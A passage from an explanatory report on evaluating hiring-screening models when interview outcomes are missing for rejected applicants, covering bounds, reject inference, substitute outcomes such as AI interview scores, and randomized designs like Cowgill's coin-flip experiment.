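For example, suppose the firm compares accuracy, the share of applicants for whom the decision is right. With no limit on hidden selection, the recruiters' accuracy is between 6.4% and 84.4%, and the model's is between 14.4% and 92.4%. The model is between 10.6 percentage points less accurate and 26.6 points more accurate than the recruiters. Subtracting one accuracy range from the other gives a much wider range, from 70 points worse to 86 points better, because it ignores that the recruiters and the model would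 both decline to interview 594 of the applicants, whose outcomes therefore affect both accuracies equally.

Guerdan and colleagues prove that this gives no improvement for yield, because the recruiters' yield is already known and the model's yield doesn't depend on people neither would interview.

The firm can also use a decision rule. Dominitz and Manski argue in *Comprehensive OOS Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms with Statistical Decision Theory* that researchers should evaluate algorithms across the populations they might be applied to, instead of relying on standard held-out tests. Rambachan and colleagues derive a rule that chooses the option with the best worst-case result. Under the half-to-equal limit, that rule would keep the recruiters, because their 29.1% yield is certain and the model's could be as low as 21.2%. The rule is cautious and would reject almost any new model, since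 only the current process has a known yield.

Another rule is to minimise the largest possible loss from a wrong choice. Out of 220 interviews, the firm could lose up to 17.4 passes by wrongly adopting the model and up to 18 by wrongly keeping the recruiters. This rule narrowly favours the model, but a slightly lower limit on the pass rate would reverse the answer. With no limit, the rule would strongly favour the model, simply because so many outcomes are missing that its picks might turn out to be excellent. The firm therefore still has to justify a limit when it uses this rule.

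If reasonable limits and rules lead to different decisions, the range can still help identify which missing outcomes matter most. In a further test on the LendingClub data, Mansouri recovered about 16% of the hidden outcomes, choosing those expected to narrow the range most. This removed a median of 61% of the uncertainty that came from missing outcomes, compared with 16% when outcomes were chosen at random. A lender or hospital may be able to find such outcomes in another organization's records, but a rejected applicant has no interview result until the firm interviews them.

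## Substitutes for the missing outcome

If a firm never interviewed an applicant, it may still be able to replace the missing outcome with a model's prediction, the recruiters' judgement, the applicant's later career, a known pass rate for the whole pool or the score from an automated interview. Each substitute is valid only under an assumption about how it relates to the outcome.

### Filling in predictions

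Lenders never learn whether the applicants they rejected would have repaid a loan. In credit analysis, reject inference means estimating these missing outcomes and adding them to the data.

The simplest method is to train a model on interviewed applicants and use its predictions as outcomes for the rest. In the invented example, such a model would predict that 60 of the 240 type A applicants without an interview (25%) and 216 of the 540 type B applicants without one (40%) would pass. The proposed screening model's yield would then be 37.3%, the same as the reweighted estimate, because both methods assume no selection on unobservables. The predictions add no information about whether that assumption is true.

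The completed data set also looks more informative than it is. The 60 real outcomes for type B give a pass rate with a margin of error of about 12 points, but an analyst who treated all 600 outcomes as real would calculate a margin of about 4 points.

Another method, hard cutoff augmentation, turns each prediction into a pass or fail label. With a cutoff of 30%, the firm would label all 540 type B applicants as passes and all 240 type A applicants as failures. Type B's pass rate would rise to 94%, type A's would fall to 10%, and the proposed model would appear to have a yield of 78.7%. The model favours type B, so the firm would be evaluating it with labels based on the assumption that type B is better.

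*AI-BAAM* (2025), a paper on credit scoring for small businesses in Malaysia, uses similarly circular reasoning. It scored rejected applicants with a model trained on approved ones, found that none scored as low-risk, and concluded that the rejections reflected genuine credit risk. The scores are consistent with the lender's decisions, but they don't show how many of the rejected businesses would have repaid.

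Analysts can instead use parcelling, which assumes that rejected applicants are riskier than accepted ones with similar scores. It can allow for hidden selection if the analyst chooses the right difference in risk. If applicants without an interview would pass half as often as interviewed ones, for example, the model's yield is 21.2%, the lower end of the half-to-equal range calculated earlier. Parcelling gives only one point from such a range. As *An Overview on the Landscape of R Packages for Credit Scoring* (2020) points out, the choice of difference rests entirely on expert judgement, and the analyst can't test it.

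### How well reject inference works

Most studies of reject inference have tested it only on accepted applicants. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) had better evidence because a lender in Spain had approved 1,967 small loans at random. Of these, 66% went bad, compared with 39% of the loans the lender had approved in the usual way.

They trained models with several methods and tested them on the random loans. The last column below gives the share of bad loans if the lender accepted the 20–40% of applicants each model ranked safest.

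| Treatment of rejected applicants in training | AUC | Bad loans |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored | 0.798 | 23.9% |
| All labelled bad | 0.668 | 31.4% |
| Labelled using credit bureau scores | 0.798 | 25.1% |
| Hard cutoff | 0.803 | 24.6% |
| Parcelling | 0.804 | 24.0% |
| Accepted applicants reweighted instead | 0.804 | 23.5% |
| Selected applicants labelled | 0.817 | 22.1% |

Labelling every rejected applicant as bad gave the worst results, even though most of them probably would have defaulted. The method in the last row, which Kozodoi and colleagues developed, leaves out rejected applicants who are either very different from the accepted ones or almost the same. It then labels only those with the most extreme predictions. Compared with ignoring rejected applicants, it lowered the share of bad loans by less than two percentage points, and Kozodoi and colleagues describe the potential of reject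 inference for training as modest.

Filling in outcomes helped much more with evaluation. The researchers took each rejected applicant's probability of default from an existing score, drew a random outcome with that probability, and calculated the model's accuracy on accepted and rejected applicants together. They repeated this many times and averaged the results. The typical error in the estimated AUC was 0.011, compared with 0.123 using accepted applicants alone and 0.128 after reweighting those applicants. Unlike reweighting, a score can extrapolate to kinds of applicants the lender never accepted.

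That success may not transfer to hiring, because the lender's approval process was fully automated and so probably used little information missing from the data. In simulations where staff overrode the automatic decisions because of a hidden characteristic, the estimates became less accurate, although they were still better than those from accepted applicants alone.

### Looking for a fact that recruiters ignored

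Some reject inference methods try to estimate hidden selection from the data using a shadow variable. This is a recorded fact that helps predict the outcome but is unrelated to the decision among people with the same outcome and the same other recorded information. The methods can then use differences in this variable between accepted and rejected applicants to infer how the rejected applicants' missing outcomes differ from the accepted applicants' outcomes.

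*The price of a weak shadow variable* (Bücker, 2026) shows how hard it is to find a suitable shadow variable. The paper re-examines a 2013 study, which Bücker co-wrote, of 9,780 credit applications to a German bank. The original analysis used the number of months an applicant had lived at their current address as the shadow variable because it had almost no relationship with the bank's decisions, but it had almost no relationship with repayment either. The resulting estimate put a good borrower's odds of acceptance at 939 times those of a bad borrower with the same recorded characteristics, but the new analysis found that the data were consistent with anything from 1.6 to about 630,000 times.

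None of the bank's 13 recorded characteristics was a suitable shadow variable. Bücker proves that we should expect this when a lender makes the best possible use of its data to predict the same outcome as the analyst, since the lender will use any characteristic that helps. Recruiters may overlook more than lenders who use a credit score, so a hiring firm has a better chance than a bank of finding a shadow variable. The firm would still have to show that recruiters ignored the variable completely, because in Bücker's simulations a partly used characteristic was no better than a fully used one.

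### Trusting recruiters where they agree

Recruiters' decisions can also serve as a substitute, if the firm relies on them only where recruiters consistently agree. De-Arteaga and colleagues turned this idea into a full procedure for data in which only one expert has assessed each case:

1. Train a model to predict the experts' decisions, and check that its probabilities are calibrated.
2. Find the cases where it predicts one decision with high probability, such as 95%.
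3. Give each expert's past decisions slightly more weight in turn, and drop cases where this changes the prediction substantially, since one person's habits may be driving it.
4. Use the experts' decision as the label in the remaining cases, and the observed outcome everywhere else.

The method can also use consistent approvals. At the child-abuse hotline, giving a high-risk label to cases that call workers consistently sent for investigation helped the model detect dangers that the official outcome did not capture. A firm filling in missing interview results, however, would mainly use consistent rejections.

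With a 5% threshold, the method would add no labels in the invented example, because recruiters interviewed at least 10% of each type. It would add labels if the firm recorded who listed Python. Recruiters interviewed only 10 of the 400 type B applicants who didn't list it, or 2.5%, so the method would label the other 390 as failures. The model's estimated yield would then fall from 27.5% to 16.8%. But two of the ten interviewed candidates passed, and at that rate about 78 of the 390 labeled as failures would pass too.

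If all recruiters wrongly believe that good engineers always list Python, the third step won't reveal the mistake, because the prediction doesn't depend on any one recruiter. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest comparing the experts' consistent decisions across demographic groups, but a difference would be a warning rather than proof of bias. According to *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, their method neither solves nor worsens the problem of unobservables, because cases where private information led experts to different decisions don't receive the new labels.

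A firm could instead ask recruiters to estimate how each rejected applicant would have done. But the technical recruiters in Lerner and Bergman's experiment did little better than chance, so these estimates would add a lot of error.

### Later careers

Rejected applicants usually find work elsewhere, and many list it on a public profile. If another employer hired a rejected applicant for a similar job soon afterwards, that is some evidence that the applicant could have passed the first firm's interview.

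For *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (2025), Aka, Palikot and colleagues collected LinkedIn profiles for 3,641 people five months after they applied for a junior software job. The recruitment platform had invited some applicants to an interview with an AI system. Among those it invited, 41% of the people recruiters later shortlisted reported a new job, compared with 22% of everyone who completed the AI interview and 16% of those who didn't complete it.

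The researchers interpret part of the pattern in these figures as motivation rather than ability. Even people who completed the AI interview and failed it were more likely to report a new job (21%) than people who never took it. An excellent candidate who is content in their current job may have no new job to report.

The firm's decision can also affect the substitute, because some shortlisted candidates' new jobs may be the one they applied for. An analyst should exclude jobs at the hiring firm and count only similar roles elsewhere. Even then, the comparison assumes that other employers have similar standards and that applicants were equally keen to move and equally likely to update their profiles. If other employers share the recruiters' prejudices, candidates' later careers will make those prejudices look justified.

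### Known facts about the whole pool

Sometimes an analyst knows how common an outcome is overall without knowing who has it. Suppose the hypothetical firm knew that 25% of its 1,000 applicants would pass. It has seen 64 of those 250 passes, so 186 of the 780 people without an interview would pass. The model's yield would be 13.5% if all 186 were type A and 30.5% if all were type B. Without the overall rate, the range for the yield was 5.1% to 89.6%.

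Balachandar, Garg and Pierson (2024), in *Domain Constraints Improve Risk Prediction When Outcome Data Is Missing*, used this idea to predict breast cancer. Their data covered 54,746 British women aged 45 or under, of whom 51% had a mammogram in the next ten years. About 3% of those who did were diagnosed with cancer. They required their model to give an overall rate of 2%, based on published statistics, which implies a rate of about 1% among the women without a mammogram.

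Women under 50 rarely have mammograms in Britain unless there is some reason for concern, so the younger women with results had unusually high risk. Without the constraint, the model wrongly estimated that cancer risk rises and then falls with age. Adding the constraint produced a more plausible estimate, in which risk increases with age.

Balachandar and colleagues added a second constraint, that some characteristics, such as height, affect whether a woman has a mammogram only through her risk of cancer. The equivalent in hiring would be a characteristic that influences recruiters only to the extent that it predicts success. This is a strong assumption, particularly for a firm that wants to test its recruiters' judgement.

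The researchers could check some predictions on women who had no mammogram in the ten years but attended a later visit. In the fifth of these women with the highest predicted risk, 4.1% were diagnosed with cancer during follow-up, compared with 1.6% in the lowest fifth. This is unusually direct evidence about people with missing outcomes, although women who return for another visit may differ from those who don't.

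Employers will struggle to find a reliable estimate of the share of all their applicants who would pass an interview. Nobody publishes this figure for individual firms, whereas health authorities estimate how common a disease is. A rate from another office that interviewed every applicant would help only if the two offices had similar applicants and standards.

### Automated interviews

An AI system can interview far more people than a hiring team can, so a firm could offer every applicant an automated interview and use the score for those who have no result from a human interview. Aka and colleagues studied such a system at micro1, a recruitment platform affiliated with two of the paper's authors. A large language model asks job-related questions for 30 to 40 minutes, follows up on the answers and rates each skill in a report for the recruiter.

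In the first experiment, 4,323 people applied for four technical jobs. The platform invited all of them to an AI interview, and 1,108 completed it. The researchers randomly assigned these 1,108 to recruiters who saw the résumé and the AI report, or to recruiters who saw only the résumé and a score based on it. Hiring managers then interviewed the 140 shortlisted candidates without knowing which group they came from.

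Among candidates chosen with the report, 46% passed, compared with 29% of those chosen without it, counting people who missed the final interview as failures. The difference of 17.5 percentage points has a margin of error of about 17 points, so the true benefit could be very small.

The second experiment tested the whole process by randomly dividing 34,493 applicants for a junior software job between a process with an AI interview (25,536 people) and a conventional one (8,957). Recruiters shortlisted 35 people from each group. Hiring managers, who didn't know which group each candidate came from, passed 19 from the AI process and 12 from the conventional one. The difference is 20 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 23 points. The researchers estimate that up to 4.5 points of the difference could be due to recruiters having more people to choose from in the AI group.

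Both comparisons avoid the selective labels problem because they are between the yields of two shortlists, and final interviews supplied the outcomes for both. They suggest that AI interviews help recruiters choose, but they don't show that an AI score can replace the missing outcome for a candidate who wasn't shortlisted.

### Who takes an automated interview

About 75% of the people invited in each experiment did not complete the AI interview, so which results are missing depends on applicants' choices rather than recruiters'. At the same completion rate, the firm in the invented example would have scores for about 150 type B applicants, compared with 60 human interview results. This is more data, but it covers only applicants who chose to spend half an hour or more on an AI interview.

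Aka and colleagues found that experience, education, gender and résumé score together explained less than 1% of the variation in who dropped out. Weighting completers to match all applicants on this recorded information would therefore change little. The two groups may still differ, because most of the reasons for dropping out are unrecorded.

The researchers also predicted each person's chance of passing the AI interview and found no clear relationship between that chance and dropping out after adjusting for other characteristics. But they trained the prediction model on people who completed the interview, so it can't show whether those who dropped out were better or worse in ways the data don't capture. In an experiment they cite (Avery and colleagues, 2026), requiring an AI-assessed interview reduced the share of people who continued their applications by about 53%, with the largest effect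 among the most qualified applicants and among women. If the same happened at the hypothetical firm, the group with scores would underrepresent some of the applicants the firm most wanted to find.

### Checking a substitute on people with both measures

Before using any substitute, a firm should compare it with the real outcome for applicants who have both. It should do this separately for different kinds of applicant and leave out anyone whose outcome was used to build the substitute. It should also check that the interviewers had not seen the substitute.

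Aka and colleagues made such a comparison with past data on 4,372 candidates for 183 roles. All the candidates had completed an AI interview and a final human one. The researchers trained models on half the candidates to predict the result of the human interview, then tested them on the other half. Adding the AI ratings to the résumé score and other basic information raised the AUC from 0.62 to 0.79 for junior roles and from 0.78 to 0.86 for other roles.

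Every candidate in this test had reached a final interview, so the test has selective labels too. Recruiters had usually seen the AI results before deciding whom to send forward. Candidates with weak AI scores probably needed other strengths to get that far, which could make the scores look less useful than they are. The scores could also look more useful than they are, because the researchers can't rule out that some recruiters passed AI results on to the hiring managers.

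An independent software developer reviewed transcripts of 60 AI interviews and agreed with 96% of the system's judgements about whether a candidate had shown a particular skill. This is good evidence that the system grades answers sensibly, but weaker evidence that those answers predict success in the human interview or the job.

Even a strong relationship among interviewed candidates can be consistent with different conclusions about everyone else. Suppose every type B applicant in the example completes an AI interview, and the recruiters never see the scores.

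| Type B applicants | High AI score | Low AI score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviewed and passed | 18 | 6 | 24 |
| Interviewed and failed | 9 | 24 + 3 = 27 | 36 |
| Not interviewed | 189 | 351 | 540 |

The score looks useful, since 67% of interviewed candidates with high scores passed, compared with 18% of those with low scores. If the same rates applied to the 540 candidates, about 35% of them would pass, and the proposed model's yield would be 33.7%, above the recruiters' 29.1%.

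The analyst could also read the table in the other direction. Among interviewed candidates, 75% of those who passed had high scores, as did 25% of those who failed. If the same is true of the 540, and p is their pass rate, then

0.75p + 0.25(1 − p) = 0.35,

which gives p = 20%. The model's yield would be 22.5%, below the recruiters'.

The 35% estimate assumes that recruiters knew nothing useful beyond an applicant's type and AI score. The 20% estimate allows them to have private information about who would pass, but it assumes that the AI score is a shadow variable. This fails if recruiters looked for the same skills that the AI interview measures, because the people they chose would then score higher than others with the same outcome. The 20% estimate also has a margin of error of about 25 points.

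The firm can't tell from its records which assumption is closer to the truth. It would have to interview some of the 540 to find out. That might not take many interviews. In experiments with three lending data sets, Scarone and Baeza-Yates (2026) found that approving 2–5% of rejected applicants was enough to reveal how badly selective outcomes were distorting a lender's models.

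## Interviewing some candidates at random

A firm can learn how rejected applicants would have done by interviewing some of them. If it chooses them at random, they are typical of the rest by design, so the analyst doesn't have to assume anything about what the recruiters knew. The firm can draw a random sample of all rejected applicants, randomise interviews only for applicants on whom the model and the recruiters disagree, or randomly assign applicants to different screening processes.

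### A random sample of rejected applicants

Recruiters first choose whom to interview as usual. A computer then draws a random sample of the people they rejected, and the firm interviews those people too. Before the draw, the firm should remove anyone it could not hire, such as applicants without a required degree.

The firm can give some applicants a higher chance of selection than others, as long as it records the chances. In the invented example, most of the uncertainty about the proposed model comes from the 540 type B applicants whom the recruiters rejected, so the firm should draw mainly from them. Suppose it interviews 140 and 28 pass, a rate of 20%. The model picks at random within each type, so the same rate should apply to the 162 people it would pick from this group. If type A applicants pass at 25%, as before, the model's yield would be 22.5%, with a margin of error of about five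 points. The recruiters' yield was 29.1%, so the firm should keep its recruiters.

If the model ranked applicants within each type, the firm would need to draw from the people the model would pick. The firm can also include some applicants whom neither the model nor the recruiters favour. This costs more, but it lets the firm estimate how many good applicants both miss and use the same data to test other models. The analyst weights each person by the inverse of their chance of selection, as in inverse propensity weighting, but doesn't have to estimate these chances because the firm set them.

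### How many interviews the firm needs

The proposed model beats the recruiters if the rejected type B applicants would pass at more than 28.9%, the breakdown value calculated earlier. The number of interviews needed depends on how far the true rate is from that threshold. Let p₀ be the threshold and p₁ the true pass rate. The usual formula is

n = [1.96 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)².

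The 1.96 gives the test a 5% chance of finding a difference, in either direction, when there is none. The 0.84 gives it an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the assumed size, which statisticians call 80% power. If the true rate is 40%, the formula gives

n = (0.888 + 0.412)² / 0.111² = 137,

or about 140 interviews. Other pass rates need very different numbers.

| True pass rate of rejected type B applicants | Interviews needed |
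|---|---|
| 10% | about 40 |
| 20% | about 190 |
| 35% | about 450 |
| 40% | about 140 |
| 50% | about 40 |

A firm can therefore find out with fairly few interviews that a model would perform very badly. Confirming a small advantage takes many more, but a wrong decision also does less harm when the two yields are close.

The number of people interviewed matters more than their share of the pool. Scarone and Baeza-Yates needed outcomes for only 2–5% of rejected loan applicants, but 5% of the 540 type B applicants would be 27 people.

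The firm should decide in advance how many candidates to interview at random. If it checks the results after every few interviews and stops as soon as they look significant, it will find false differences more than 5% of the time. The 28.9% threshold comes from past interviews, so if interviewers have since become stricter, the newly interviewed applicants will look worse than the recruiters' earlier choices even if they are equally good.

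### Randomising where the model and the recruiters disagree

The firm can avoid relying on past results by testing the model's choices and the recruiters' choices at the same time. It only needs to randomise the applicants on whom the model and the recruiters disagree, since the others don't affect which of the two has the higher yield.

In the example, the model and the recruiters would both select about 34 people, and each would select another 186 whom the other would reject. Suppose the firm interviews the 34 and flips a coin for each of the other 372. It would interview about 93 of the people selected only by the model and 93 of those selected only by the recruiters, for its usual total of 220. The test requires no extra interviews, but about half of the people selected only by the recruiters would miss out on an interview they would otherwise have had.

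For this to work, recruiters have to judge every applicant without knowing what the model recommended. That can be difficult because recruiters can often look up an applicant's status in the firm's database. If they see that someone they rejected has an interview, they may investigate and change how they judge later applicants.

### A coin flip at a software employer

In an experiment at a large company hiring software engineers, Cowgill tested a screening model without asking recruiters for a separate opinion on each applicant. The company had trained the model on several hundred thousand past applications to predict who would receive an offer. The model used education, work history, listed skills and the other words on each résumé.

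It scored about 40,000 new applications. About 800 of them, received over roughly a year, had an estimated 10% or higher chance of an offer. The company chose this threshold partly because it could handle the extra interviews without distracting its engineers too much.

Each of the 800 then had a 50% chance of a guaranteed interview. The rest went through the usual human screening, as did everyone the algorithm had scored below 10%.

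Human screeners approved about half of the high-scoring applicants who had no guarantee of an interview. In the guaranteed group, about 80% were interviewed. About 20% of each group withdrew before an interview, usually because they had accepted another job. The guarantee therefore added interviews for about 30% of the group, all high-scoring applicants whom the screeners would have rejected.

To see how to calculate their pass rate, suppose the 800 split evenly. Let P be the number of passes among the 200 people in each group whom both the algorithm and the screeners would choose.

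| | Guaranteed interview | Usual screening | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 400 | 400 | 0 |
| Interviewed | 320 | 200 | 120 |
| Passed | P + 44 | P | 44 |

Because the coin flip created two similar groups, P should be about the same in both and cancels out. The pass rate of the candidates only the algorithm wanted is

extra passes / extra interviews = 44/120 = 37%.

The 37% is Cowgill's result, and the 44 is worked backwards from it. If the groups differ in size, the analyst uses passes and interviews per applicant instead of totals.

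This is the marginal-candidate calculation used earlier to compare strict and lenient recruiters, but a coin flip makes its assumptions easier to defend. The flip is random. It never took an interview away from anyone, so the guaranteed group includes everyone the screeners would have chosen. The interviewers didn't know who had a guarantee, so the guarantee couldn't affect their judgement. The company made an offer to anyone who passed, so the added candidates weren't competing with the others for a fixed number of jobs.

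### What the experiment found

The March 2020 draft has the placeholder "X%" where it should give how far the 37% exceeds the pass rates of other groups. Its introduction says that candidates chosen only by the algorithm were 14% more likely to pass than those chosen by both the algorithm and the screeners, but it is unclear whether this means a relative difference of 14% or a gap of 14 percentage points.

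The result may also be imprecise. With 400 applicants in each group, the margin of error on the 37% would be roughly 17 points if the pass rate among candidates whom both wanted was about 30%.

The paper may never be finished. The CV that Cowgill (2026) posted in May doesn't list it among selected publications, papers under review or work in progress.

Cowgill used the same method for later outcomes. For offer acceptance, this meant dividing the extra acceptances by the extra offers. About 87% of the candidates chosen only by the algorithm accepted their offers. This rate is about 15% above the control group's average according to the results section, but 18% above it according to the abstract.

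Those who joined were also 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations more productive, measured by lines of code added and deleted. Colleagues review all new code at the company, which limits padding, but lines of code are a crude measure of an engineer's work. The estimate also depends on few people, because with 44 extra passes and an 87% acceptance rate, the guarantee would have added only about 38 employees.

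The draft reports that the gains came from less traditional candidates, such as those without a referral or a degree from an elite college. Interviewers rated the candidates the algorithm chose higher on cultural fit and leadership, but not on general aptitude.

The experiment tested only applicants with high scores from the algorithm. The other 39,000 or so had no guaranteed interviews, so the experiment can't show how many good candidates the algorithm would miss. The 800 high scorers supplied about 30% of the company's hires from this pool, and the other 70% or so came from applicants the algorithm had scored below 10%. The results support interviewing high-scoring applicants whom screeners would reject, but they don't show that the company could have done without its screeners.

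### Why interviewers must not know who was added

Interviewers who know that the recruiters rejected a candidate may look harder for weaknesses. Suppose 56 of the 140 type B applicants in the example (40%) deserve to pass, but sceptical interviewers fail a quarter of those 56. Only 42 would then pass, a rate of 30%, and the model would appear barely better than the recruiters. Interviewers enthusiastic about the model could create the opposite error.

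The firm should put the added candidates into the normal interview schedule, with the same interviewers and paperwork as everyone else. It should keep the model's scores and the record of who was added in a separate file until the interviewers have submitted their decisions. At the company Cowgill studied, the database entry for a guaranteed interview looked as if a human screener had approved the candidate.

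Screeners also need to review résumés without seeing the model's recommendations. Among applicants who hadn't withdrawn, Cowgill's screeners agreed with the algorithm's recommendation 85% of the time when they knew about it and only 60% when they didn't. If the control group's screeners had known, they would have interviewed about 70% of all the group's high-scoring applicants instead of 50%, and the guarantee would have added only 10 interviews per 100 applicants instead of 30.

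Other experiments also suggest that an algorithm's output influences people. Avery and colleagues found that showing evaluators applicants' AI scores closed a gender gap in their assessments. The evaluators' judgements were therefore no longer independent of the AI, though the effect may be welcome. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues had 528 people screen candidates with help from racially biased simulated AI models, and concluded that biased recommendations limit people's agency.

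### Randomly assigning applicants to whole processes

A firm can also randomly assign each applicant to one of two complete screening processes and compare the results. The hypothetical firm might assign 1,000 applicants to its recruiters and another 1,000 to the model, then interview 220 from each group. If the earlier pass rates are right, 64 of those chosen by the recruiters would pass, compared with 82 of those chosen by the model.

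The comparison has no missing outcomes because it counts the passes each process produced from the applicants assigned to it. As in the comparison of recruiters, applicants who were never interviewed count as zero. A firm could count later outcomes the same way, such as how many people from each group of 1,000 were still employed a year later, although it wouldn't know how the applicants it didn't hire would have performed in the job.

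Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, used this design to compare human interviewers with an AI voice agent. They worked with PSG Global Solutions, which recruits customer service staff in the Philippines for large US and European companies. The firm received 70,884 applications from March to June 2025, of which 67,056 were eligible. The researchers randomly assigned 40,103 eligible applicants to an AI interview and 13,557 to a human one, and let the other 13,396 choose. Both interviewers followed the same guide. Human recruiters then reviewed each applicant's interview and skills test, and decided whether to make an offer.

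The table shows the results as a share of everyone assigned to each kind of interviewer.

| Outcome | Human interviewer | AI interviewer | Difference in points (95% margin) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 8.7% | 9.7% | 1.0 (± 0.6) |
| Started the job | 5.6% | 6.6% | 1.0 (± 0.5) |
| Still employed after one month | 4.6% | 5.4% | 0.8 (± 0.4) |

The recruiters knew whether a human or an AI had conducted each interview, and they gave the AI's interviews higher scores. Some of the extra offers could therefore reflect more generous scoring. But if recruiters had lowered their standards, we might expect more of the new employees to leave quickly. In both groups, about 82% of those who started were still there after a month. A month is a short time, but a later version of the paper (Jabarian and Henkel, 2026) also reports no decline in the productivity of the people hired.

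The difference in retention depends on whom the analyst counts. Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* says that among people who started the job, those interviewed by the AI were 6% more likely to stay. In the paper, the 6% applies to everyone who accepted an offer, including people who never started, and the difference disappears among those who did start. Either comparison could mislead, because interviewers and recruiters had already influenced who was in each group. Comparing everyone assigned avoids this problem.

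Applicants' own choices can bias a comparison in the same way. Of the applicants who could choose their interviewer, 78% picked the AI, and they had lower test scores than those who picked a human. If the company had offered AI interviews to volunteers and compared the results, the AI would have interviewed weaker applicants.

Zhao and Wei describe the experiment's evidence on outcomes as unusually direct, but the experiment tests interviewers, not a model that chooses people from their résumés. The company did little screening before the interview and invited most applicants. In August, Ali (2026) registered a trial, *AI Integration in Hiring*, that comes closer to testing whether a screening model works. It randomly assigns applicants to have their résumés evaluated with or without AI and will follow the performance of those hired.

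People who drop out should stay in the group to which the firm assigned them. In the second experiment by Aka and colleagues, six of the 70 shortlisted candidates missed their final interview. Counting them as failures gives the AI process a lead of 20 percentage points, while leaving them out raises it to 25. If the process affects who turns up, leaving out the absentees makes the two groups less comparable.

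### Choosing a design

The designs need different numbers of interviews. The estimates below assume that 25% of type A applicants and 40% of type B applicants pass, with 80% power and a 5% significance level as before.

| Design | Interviews needed in the example | Effect on normal hiring |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample of rejected type B applicants | 140 | Adds interviews |
| Coin flip where model and recruiters disagree | 370 from each side | Replaces about half of the interviews that only the recruiters wanted |
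| Random assignment to model or recruiters | 520 from each process | Gives the model control of half the applications |

The random sample needs the fewest interviews because it measures one group against a fixed threshold. The other designs measure both the model and the recruiters, so chance affects both results. Assigning whole processes takes more interviews than randomising disagreements because some interviews go to people both the model and the recruiters would have chosen. At 220 interviews per 1,000 applicants, the hypothetical firm would need about 4,000 applicants to randomise disagreements and 4,700 to assign whole processes.

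A random sample of rejected applicants is the best start for a firm that hasn't chosen a model or suspects that its recruiters overlook whole groups of people. The coin flip suits a firm that has a particular model in mind and can keep its recommendations hidden. Assigning whole processes is better if the model would change more than the choice of interviewees, for example by speeding up replies so that fewer good applicants take other jobs. It is also the simplest way to study retention and performance, but it can take a very large number of applicants. Aka and colleagues' second experiment was large, but its estimate of the difference was still imprecise.

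A smaller firm may have to combine several hiring rounds. It should then randomise within each round and each job, so that a change in standards or in the job market affects both groups equally.

### Costs and fairness to candidates

The 140 extra interviews would increase the hypothetical firm's interviewing by 64%, but the good candidates they find would offset some of the cost. If an interview costs 0.2 of the value of a successful candidate, 140 interviews cost the equivalent of 28 successes. The firm breaks even if 20% pass and it can hire everyone who passes. At a pass rate of 10% it loses the equivalent of 14 successes, and at 40% it gains 28. The net cost of random interviews is therefore highest when the recruiters were right to reject people.

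Random interviews also burden the candidates, who have to prepare and may take time off work. Many of those added at random will fail. The firm can reduce the burden by excluding people who don't meet its real requirements, keeping the interview short and paying travel costs. It should also make sure that every interview could lead to a job. Interviewing people for vacancies that don't exist would waste their time and probably change how seriously interviewers judged them.

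Adding interviews is easier to defend than taking them away. Cowgill's coin flip gave some applicants an extra chance at an interview and left the rest with the usual process. Flipping a coin whenever the recruiters and the model disagree also denies interviews to some people the recruiters wanted. That may still be reasonable when nobody knows which chooses better, but the firm should be more cautious if it already has good evidence that one does.

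Blinding also raises a question of honesty. At Cowgill's company, neither the candidates nor the interviewers knew about the experiment, and the database attributed the algorithm's choices to people. A firm could be more open without spoiling the test by telling all applicants and interviewers that it chooses some candidates at random, but not which ones. Zhao and Wei note that applicants judge a hiring process partly by its consistency, its explanations and whether it treats them with respect.

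In Jabarian and Henkel's study, the AI told applicants at the start that it was not human and that a recruiter would make the decision. The researchers registered the study as *Voice AI and Job Interviews* (2025) before it began, and a university ethics board approved it. A company testing its own process may not need such approval, but it could still ask someone outside the hiring team to review the plan.

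Automated interviews reduce the burden on employers more than on applicants. In Aka and colleagues' second experiment, about 6,400 people completed the 30–40 minute AI interview, which took them between 3,200 and 4,300 hours in total. The recruiters shortlisted 35 people from that process.

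## Evaluating a model that already decides who is interviewed

A firm that adopts a screening model still has to check whether the model chooses well, because jobs and applicants change. After adoption, however, the firm's hiring records come from the model's decisions instead of its recruiters'. The main difficulty with the earlier methods was that recruiters may know things that the data leave out. A model can use only its inputs, and the firm can save all of them. Two applicants with the same inputs get the same score, so there is no selection on unobservables.

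Researchers can even reproduce such decisions exactly. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) studied 4 million applications that one vendor's algorithms had screened for many employers. Because the algorithms always give the same output for the same input, the researchers could calculate the result each applicant would have received at every position, including those they never applied for.

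If the firm interviews everyone above a fixed cut-off and nobody below it, applicants above the cut-off have an interview probability of 1 and the rest have a probability of 0. Overlap then fails for everyone below the cut-off, and inverse propensity weighting would require dividing by zero. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (2026) reports that existing methods fail drastically on records from such rules because they rely on some randomness in past decisions. Collecting more applications doesn't help, since every new outcome would still come from someone above the cut-off.

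Applicants' later careers may also become less useful as a substitute outcome if other employers use the same vendor, because a good applicant whom the model rejects is then less likely to get a similar job elsewhere that would reveal the mistake. Among people who applied to ten positions in Bommasani and colleagues' data, the algorithms recommended rejecting 4% from all ten, more than expected by chance.

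### How a mistake lasts

Suppose the firm in the invented example uses a model that selects candidates from whichever type has the higher pass rate so far. The firm already has many results for type A, which passes at 25%, and then interviews five people of type B, whose true pass rate is 40%. There is a 7.8% chance (0.6⁵) that all five fail. If they do, the model estimates type B's pass rate at 0% and assigns all 220 interviews to type A. The firm gets no more results for type B, so the estimate never changes. About 55 candidates pass in each round of hiring, compared with about 88 if all 220 interviews had gone to type B.

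One pass out of five would also be too few, because 20% is still below type A's 25%. The probability of exactly one pass is 25.9%. Adding the probability of no passes gives the model about a 34% chance of ranking the better type second after five interviews. The opposite mistake tends to correct itself, because when the first few results make a type look better than it is, the model selects more people of that type for interviews and the estimate falls.

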